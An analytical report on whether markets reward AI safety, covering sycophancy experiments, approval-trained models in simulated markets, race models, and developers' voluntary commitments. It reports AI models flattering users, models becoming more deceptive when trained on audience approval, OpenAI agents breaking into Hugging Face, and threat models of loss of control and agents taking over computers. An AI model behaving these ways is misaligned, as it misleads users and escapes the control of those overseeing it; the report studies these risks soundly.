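Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until April 3, 2026, according to an OpenAI help page. The January announcement changed nothing for developers using the model through OpenAI's API. Meanwhile, Altman had told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* (2026). So the company could still grow quickly with its safer line of models, at least after it had adjusted their personality.

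Users' reactions still guide that adjustment. In its release notes, OpenAI described a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, as directly reflecting user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Legal pressure has also continued, with eight state attorneys general suing the company in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Do people prefer flattery in controlled tests?

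A company's A/B test shows what its users did, but HH differed from the previous model in memory, knowledge and other ways, so its test can't isolate the effect of flattery. Researchers can change the flattery and keep most other things constant.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), a 2025 preprint published in *Science* in 2026, is the source of the complaint that developers "lack incentives to curb sycophancy". The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users said they had done. On ordinary requests for advice, the models did so 47% more often than human advisers. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them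 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran two experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality, were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again, and trusted it 6 to 9% more. In the live conversations, people who got flattery became more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

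The size of these effects depends on the comparison. In the live experiment, the researchers told the unflattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Most people would prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that condemns them, and few companies would sell the second kind. A developer deciding whether to tone down flattery would want to compare it with a fair-minded answer.

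In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each had short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabeled assistants, in random order. One assistant agreed with them, another stayed neutral and the third challenged their reasoning. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

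About 273 people chose the flattering assistant and about 227 chose one of the other two. A developer that sold only the neutral assistant would therefore lose many customers in this market, but not all of them. The finding counts more heavily against letting users choose a personality from a menu, as ChatGPT does, because most people picked the option that worried the researchers.

Novelty doesn't seem to explain the preference. Another of the studies assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to none, and those with an assistant talked to it every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. They also ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. That gap is small, but if it is real, the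 product harmed customers in a way they didn't attribute to it, so the harm gave them no reason to leave.

Three of the researchers had already reported in *Nature* that training a model to be warm can reduce its accuracy and increase its sycophancy. This is relevant to OpenAI's attempt to build models with GPT-4o's warmth but not its faults.

The most recent experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), makes the evidence less clear. Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one with no special instructions, and two told to flatter users, either mildly or heavily. They tested how well each version stuck to the correct answer when a user kept insisting on a wrong one. They also had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the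 four versions.

| Version | Correct under pressure | What users thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than all the others |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |
| Heavily flattering | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

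Users rated their satisfaction with the objective version 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, so a developer that made the ordinary version more candid would lose goodwill. Making it more flattering produced no detectable gain. Perhaps the ordinary model already flattered people as much as they wanted, since it agreed with users' stated opinions at least about 72% of the time on standard tests.

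If this result holds, the market pushes developers toward a moderately sycophantic product but no further. That is less alarming than an endless competition in flattery, but the existing flattery would remain. The study had only about 50 people for each version, so it could have missed modest gains from more flattery. Employees' accounts of HH suggest there may be some, because HH was more flattering than an already sycophantic model and people still came back to it more often.

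Naveed and Fain are cautious about what caused the low ratings. Their instructions changed both how often the assistant agreed and how it spoke, so users may have disliked its cool tone rather than its disagreement. A company could make the tone warmer with little loss of accuracy. If users instead objected to being told they were wrong, the company would face a much harder commercial choice.

In a second experiment, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. Customers who judged an assistant by results would have had no reason here to prefer the flattering version or to pay more for the candid one.

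All these researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked how participants felt or what they would like to do. Nobody had to spend money or give up a product they already used. OpenAI's internal figures on returning users are closer to a record of real choices, but the public knows about them only from employees' descriptions. Still, both kinds of evidence suggest that users penalise a noticeably less agreeable chatbot.

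### Training models to win customers

OpenAI's April update included customers' thumbs-up ratings in training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a simulated market to study what happens when a developer deliberately trains a model on customers' approval.

The study used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about real news stories, with two versions for each product, candidate or story. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 different members of the public, who explained their reactions and picked the version they preferred.

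El and Zou trained the writing models on the winning versions. In half the runs, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version and used another model to check the messages for falsehoods and other problems.

Each gain in the headline results came with a harm. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The models did this even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

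The "increase in sales" is the trained model's margin in head-to-head contests in which nobody bought anything. The model won 56.3% of them, 6.3 percentage points more than the 50% expected by chance. The sales and election pairs also combine results from different training runs, as the separate results show.

| Market and model | Training | Contests won | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
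| Sales, Llama | Winners only | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Winners and comments | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Winners only | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections, Llama | Winners and comments | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | Winners only | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | Winners and comments | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
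| Social media, Llama | Winners and comments | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The run that gained 6.3 points in sales had only 5.7% more misrepresentation. The 14.0% increase came from a run that gained 5.9 points. In elections, the 4.9-point gain came from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen. The social media figures all come from one run.

The general pattern survives this correction, because problems became more common in most runs. But deception and winning are less closely linked than the paired headline figures imply. Qwen's sales pitches became over 50% more likely to misrepresent the product but won almost no extra contests. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false. Training on audience reactions may encourage embellishment whether or not it helps the model win.

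El and Zou tested their product-description result on people, but not their election or social media results. Participants compared 925 pairs of descriptions and chose the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, close to its success with the simulated audience.

Neither the simulated customers nor the real participants could find out that a description was false. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. A customer who received a plastic case might return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller next time, and US consumer protection law prohibits deceptive selling. The simulation leaves out these penalties, so it cannot show whether deception would remain profitable. It is more informative about falsehoods that customers rarely discover, such as flattery. Someone who gets unjustified praise for a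 business plan may not find out for a long time.

### Customers who pushed the other way

The reaction to the HH update in April 2025 is the best evidence that customers sometimes punish an unsafe product. OpenAI reversed the update within days, without a lawsuit or an order from a regulator. But A/B testers had liked the same version that people complained about. OpenAI's most vocal users may be unlike the rest, or flattery may work only while people don't recognise it. Each tester saw the chatbot praise his own ideas, while people on social media saw it praise everybody's, including one for a soggy cereal café.

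Cheng and colleagues also suggest that people's preferences may shift once they can see a chatbot's flattery, as they might with a confidant whose compliments turn out to be insincere. They propose testing disclaimers and lessons in how chatbots behave. If they are right, a published sycophancy score could give developers a commercial reason to make their chatbots candid. But the effect may be limited, since the March version of GPT-4o, whose flattery was less ridiculous, remained the default for months.

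Some of users' complaints about safer models were fair criticisms of poor safety work. OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary refusals and preachy answers along with the warmer personalities. Some loyal users also believed that GPT-4o had helped them, including Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, who told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. A developer can win back customers who left because of clumsy lectures by improving the model's answers, much as Anthropic made its classifiers refuse fewer harmless requests. But to win back customers who want the validation itself, it has to give them some.

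A much larger consumer reaction followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and lost its contract on Friday, February 27. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. By Saturday, Claude was the most popular iPhone app in the United States, and by Monday it led on all phones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose 775% that Saturday.

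Sensor Tower (2026), a company that estimates app use, found that Americans deleted ChatGPT almost four times as often that Saturday as on the day before. Over the four days to March 3, the average daily deletion rate was three times that of the previous 30 days. Customers moved between rival products in large numbers because of a developer's position on safeguards, although the flattery experiments gave some reason to doubt they would.

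It is less clear what they were rewarding. The dispute concerned the government's use of AI, so switching to Claude did not give anyone a safer chatbot for their own use. It was also a news story with clear sides, in which the president attacked one of the companies. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Defense Department had agreed to similar red lines with OpenAI. If so, customers were reacting to Anthropic's visible sacrifice more than to a difference in the rules. Axios also called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. Downloads are free, and people who delete an app can easily reinstall it.

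The episode suggests that *R* can be large when a company publicly gives something up for a safeguard. Few safety fixes involve a public sacrifice. Users can't see that a chatbot has become slightly less likely to endorse a bad decision, and a company gets no press coverage for a test that stopped an update that made a chatbot flatter users before its release.

Business customers, like the client firms in Tsoy's model, bear the cost of accidents, so they value a safer AI model even if the people chatting with it do not. A bank, for example, has a problem if its chatbot agrees with a customer's mistaken idea of the interest rate, even if the customer is satisfied. Business customers can also test a product before signing a contract and refuse to renew the contract later.

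But a business that sells companionship benefits from its users' attachment. In 2020 OpenAI supplied its language model to Replika, an app that lets people create AI friends. Many users fell in love with their companions, and some became distraught when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. The limit came from OpenAI, which banned adult content in 2021 and parted ways with Replika after a debate among its staff.

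In the worked example, the less flattering chatbot lost $3 million a month in quiet times. To cover that, it would need to attract or keep 150,000 subscribers at $20 a month who would otherwise pay another company, ignoring the cost of serving them. That is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and close to Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate of how many people were still choosing GPT-4o each day at the end. Those people knew which model they wanted, and more than 20,000 signed petitions to keep it. Customers who would benefit from a more candid chatbot have a harder time choosing one, because they would first have to notice that theirs was flattering them.

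## Rivals: whether competitors copy a safety measure or undercut it

In the worked example, making the chatbot less flattering cost its maker $3 million a month in lost usage while users could find flattery elsewhere, and $0.5 million a month once rivals had toned down their own chatbots. Whether the change lasted depended as much on rivals' decisions as on the maker's. Rivals matter even more for extreme risks, because a careful company can lose everything in a disaster that a careless one causes.

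### How a rival can cancel one company's caution

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of a race to build powerful AI, in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The value of finishing first can weaken every developer's incentive to be careful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 100. A careful winner has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize. A hasty winner has a 20% chance, but a hasty developer always beats a careful one. If both are careful, each wins half the time and averages 49. If both are hasty, each averages 40. If only one is hasty, it averages 80 and the careful one gets nothing. Each developer does better by being hasty whatever its rival does, so both end up with 40 when they could have had 49.

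If one developer takes care anyway, on principle, the other, hastier one wins, and the public faces the same 20% risk as if both had hurried.

The example exaggerates, because the smallest head start decides everything and neither developer can react to the other. Economists have since relaxed both assumptions.

### Computing power, a prize and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers (45% at full speed), research that makes its models more capable (50%), and safety research (5%).

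Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies decide, so a company that halves its research share takes only 22.1 months to finish instead of 18. Meanwhile its safety researchers keep learning, and a year of their work cuts the danger at each later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. The downside of slowing down is that the company spends more months at each dangerous level.

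The company that leads at the end is likely, but not certain, to win a commercial prize. A one-year head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning it from a third to 55%. A catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, destroys all three companies' profits wherever it starts, but each company counts only its own lost profits.

If a company delays by one more month, its expected payoff falls by about 0.25% because profits arrive later and about 2.5% because it becomes less likely to win the prize, or 2.75% in total. The delay also reduces the danger, but the company counts only a third of this benefit, so it will wait only if the month removes three times as much danger, or about 8.3%. (Gan adds up the monthly risks, so 12 months at 1% make 12%, which is an 11% chance of catastrophe.) If a common rule delayed all three companies together,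 nobody's chance of the prize would change and the whole benefit would count, so a month that removed 0.25% would be worth waiting for.

In this model, companies that race complete the takeoff in 18 months, while the common rule that maximises their joint profits would extend it to 69 months.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
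| They race, but each must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One company slows to 0.06% and its rivals respond | 35% at the rivals | 57% |
| A common rule adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule has no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

Multiplying every company's safety share by five lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%. With that higher safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. The racing companies use part of the safety gain to go faster, as Peltzman thought drivers did. Gan also tried making safety research 25% more productive. At an unchanged speed this would have cut the chance of catastrophe to 63%, but the companies sped up and it fell only to 66%. Speeding up cancelled about a quarter of the gain, and up to a third in other runs.

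Restraint by one company alone achieves about 27% of what the common rule would. Its two rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, so they don't entirely cancel its caution. But Gan's formulas imply that the restrained company's chance of winning the prize would drop from a third to about 1%, so no company that cared about the prize would volunteer to hold back alone.

The inputs are scenario judgments, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the prize so that racing companies would use half their computing power for research. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the gain shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model also gives customer revenue no value, so the companies in the table's second row can put 25% of their computing power into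 safety and 75% into research, leaving none to serve customers. A real company with chips to pay for could not do that.

How much companies gain from a head start strongly affects the risk of catastrophe. If a head start were half as decisive, perhaps because customers could easily switch to a better model that came out later, the racing companies would use 8% of their computing power for research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. That is a larger improvement than the fivefold increase in safety work brings, and it requires no safety rule. Gan finds an even larger effect if every company published its capability research immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

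### When companies hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, companies choose one research share and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any moment and watch each other's progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold, but above it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

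Suppose a company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β, and safety progresses at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number and compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

- If the danger is below 0.5, the companies race, and pacing cannot last.
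- If it is above 1, pacing can last, and a race in which neither company ever slows cannot.
- In between, either can last, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.

If safety research advanced at 0.9 of top speed, the cutoffs would be only 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger would be enough for the companies to hold back. Gan, by contrast, found that better safety research made companies race faster. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can choose a completely safe speed, and when safety research is quick, they gain little by going faster than that. In Gan's model no speed is safe, and a month of delay removes less danger when safety research is better.

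In the middle range, the leader races even though both companies would be better off pacing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Both companies can keep pacing if each does so for as long as the other does and would race for good after any breach. For this threat to work, each must be able to see what the other is doing. AI companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and the longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build by cheating before its rival notices. Beyond a certain delay, companies in the middle range can no longer sustain pacing. A measure that lets outsiders see unreleased models could therefore change how fast companies choose to go, even if it doesn't make any one model safer.

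Companies that can observe each other may still fail to stop a race if they don't trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies deciding when to stop developing for good, each suspecting that the other may be a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, they race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. The paper opens with an example from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

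More competitors generally make matters worse in these models. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that companies shift resources from safety to speed as their number grows. Above a critical number, they race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a company that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Similarly, in Gan's model, two companies would spend 11% of their computing power on research, three would spend 50%, and four would spend 95%. This assumes that the same total danger is split among the companies. If each company brings its own danger instead, each may slow down as their number grows, though the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

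Competition had the opposite effect on Tsoy's travel agencies, which invested more in safety than was best for their industry. A travel agency loses money when its chatbot makes mistakes, and a more careful competitor avoids that loss, but a catastrophe ruins careful and careless companies alike.

Models differ on whether one company's caution makes its rivals more cautious. According to UChicago Harris, a company that can convincingly commit to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of the business. Rivals slow down a little when it is large and speed up when it is small. In his three-company scenario, the two effects cancel out, so rivals do not respond to a small act of restraint.

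### Which practices have spread

Anthropic has always claimed that caution can spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive explains how this "Race to the Top" should work: other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them, competitors match responsible practices because those practices attract talented staff, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

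Amodei's example is recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job because of some practice X, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few people have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He reports something similar with customers and the press. He offers no figures and has a stake in the claim, but the effect is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. It can only work for practices that recruits notice and care about.

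Safety frameworks fit his account fairly well, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed Anthropic in publishing one. But Meta and several others published theirs only around the Paris summit of February 2025, so governments may have influenced the later frameworks as much as competitors did.

It is harder to credit Anthropic with the reports that developers publish on a new model's tests and risks. Google researchers proposed "model cards" in 2018, and OpenAI released a long one with GPT-4 in March 2023, before Anthropic had a framework. Tests for sycophancy spread much more slowly. OpenAI promised them three years after Anthropic had built one, and only after the public ridiculed an update that made OpenAI's model flatter users. The test was cheap and the idea was public, so neither recruits nor rivals seem to have put much pressure on OpenAI to adopt it.

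The quickest case of copying came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work, with offices, badges and company laptops. Within days Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between six companies later that month, also included outside audits. This is how a race to the top should work. But OpenAI also had its own reason to agree, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier and it badly needed to regain trust.

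All these practices leave a company free to release its next model when it likes, though they may be expensive. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that is hostile to the company. That spending doesn't delay a release, and in Gan's model a company loses the prize by delaying.

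Rivals have a poorer record of copying safety practices that slow a company down or reduce its sales. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause alone if necessary. When it lost the Pentagon contract in February 2026 over its stand on military use, OpenAI announced a deal of its own within hours, though reportedly with similar limits. OpenAI did stop some training and suspend work on its next model, Astra, after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. But it had just lost control of its own agents, so it was probably not following a rival's example. The suspension was also temporary, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on public sale by December.

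Amodei draws the same line in his own plan. Anthropic would admit evaluators whatever its competitors did, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that limits on the speed of progress need coordination across the industry. He also concedes that Anthropic has more influence on others when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The practices that competitors copied must therefore be weighed against how much sooner dangerous models arrive because Anthropic is competing, which nobody has measured.

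### Whether investors leave room for caution

The cynical view that developers maximise profit whatever they promise rests on the idea that funders select for companies that do. Frontier AI needs so much computing power that only the largest technology firms and investors can pay for it, and they have little reason to back a company that might refuse to release a model they spent billions on. If one developer puts caution ahead of profit, its backers can move their money and chips to another. The companies left at the frontier will then be those that behave like profit maximisers, however sincere their founders.

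Holders of this view point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with money and computing power, offered to hire him and his colleagues, and the board took him back within days. They conclude that companies will drop safety frameworks when the frameworks become inconvenient. They also think that public attention to frameworks is harmful if it persuades legislators that companies have the problem under control, and that campaigners should treat AI developers' policy staff like any other industry's lobbyists.

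One reply to the argument that rivals will undercut safety measures is that profit-maximising companies will keep any measure that pays for itself, such as a safeguard that uses 1% of computing and prevents lawsuits. Even those who make the argument accept that much technical safety work also improves the product.

Another reply is that developers need researchers as well as investors, and researchers can leave too, which is why Amodei's story about recruits matters. But in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which counts against this reply.

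Anthropic's success is ambiguous evidence. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the company lost a Pentagon contract over its safeguards but was still beating OpenAI seven months later, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing in preparation. Investors evidently tolerate some costly principles, but that may be because the principles have been good for business. If so, Anthropic hasn't yet had to choose between principles and profit, and that choice may be harder once it answers to public shareholders.

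The selection argument is weakest in assuming that profit maximisers will always resist regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support common rules because these free them from the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In Gan's scenario, a common rule on speed also maximises the three companies' joint profits. A company that refuses to slow down alone can therefore be sincere when it asks the government to slow everyone down.

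### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Several of them asked for something like this on September 12, 2026. Amodei's essay proposed that the industry slow its progress so that safety work could keep up. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet. His plan called for outside evaluators, an agreement between companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and an attempt to include China.

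Altman agreed on the need to slow down, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Hassabis also voiced support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back international work on the tools that a slowdown would need.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's scenario, a common rule that adds at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. This is a large reduction, but most of the risk remains.

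Competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement. According to Holland & Knight, a court could treat a promise between competitors to develop more slowly as a plan to restrict output under the US Sherman Act, and existing exceptions for joint research give only partial protection. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) had raised the problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

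Competition officials were unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, because both could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

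These reassurances are narrower than they seem. The officials' model is a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this policy doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. So companies can probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but they may not be able to agree to delay releases while they fix it. By October 7, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

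Governments were not keen on the slowdown either. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Checking that everyone complied would also be hard. Amodei compared a speed limit on self-improvement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could see the difference, which is why Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace. But they can work only in companies that let them in, and a Chinese developer has no reason to do so.

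Critics also asked who would gain from a slowdown. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Amodei is winning the race he wants to slow. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits while the company behind catches up. Amodei instead promises that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A speed limit that applied equally to everyone would keep Anthropic ahead of smaller companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere, whose co-founder Aidan Gomez objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules.

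## Company commitments: which were kept, weakened or dropped

The executives who called for a slower pace in September 2026 wanted a limit that would also bind their rivals. Without one, the public has to rely on each company's voluntary promises. AI developers have made such promises since 2023, long enough to see what they did when keeping one went against their interests.

### What companies promised the White House in 2023

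Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Apple, made the same eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, for example, to let people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to protect the models from theft and to pay outsiders who found weaknesses. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to find out from public documents.

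The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that used the original wording. The promise to study risks to society, for instance, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, which made 480 answers. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company scored a point only if it had itself published convincing evidence by the end of 2024. The researchers did not use news reports or leaks.

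The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

All 16 companies described what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since such descriptions help sell the product. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing safety information. The commitment to help people recognise AI-made sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, but half of the companies make no such models and mostly got the points anyway. The eight that do averaged 84%.

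Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had given the government non-public information, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Only Google and Inflection showed that their safety teams had real authority.

A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, so a company may guard its model weights well but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Secrecy can't explain a zero for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, because they have to know about a reward to claim it. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment. The scoring can also be generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms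 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores don't show whether any company changed what it did because of its promises. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments. If so, the highest-scoring companies may have had the least to change.

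### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer gives up much less by publishing a description of a model than by not building the next one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise to halt development. As Semafor describes the old rule, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. The weapons safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 belonged to ASL-3, the third of the policy's safety levels.

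In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which, if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

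The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists are similar for today's risks but very different for future ones.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic will do regardless | What Anthropic recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards, including the classifiers, at least as strong as they are | Make a strong argument that misuse or theft of the model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
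| Help expert teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for attackers with ample money and staff |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI | Log and analyse all critical development work, research stronger security, and publish reports that an outsider has reviewed | Show that even users backed by the most powerful states, or malicious employees, couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe |

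Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons. For AI that can automate research, it wrote that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about safety. It also promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them.

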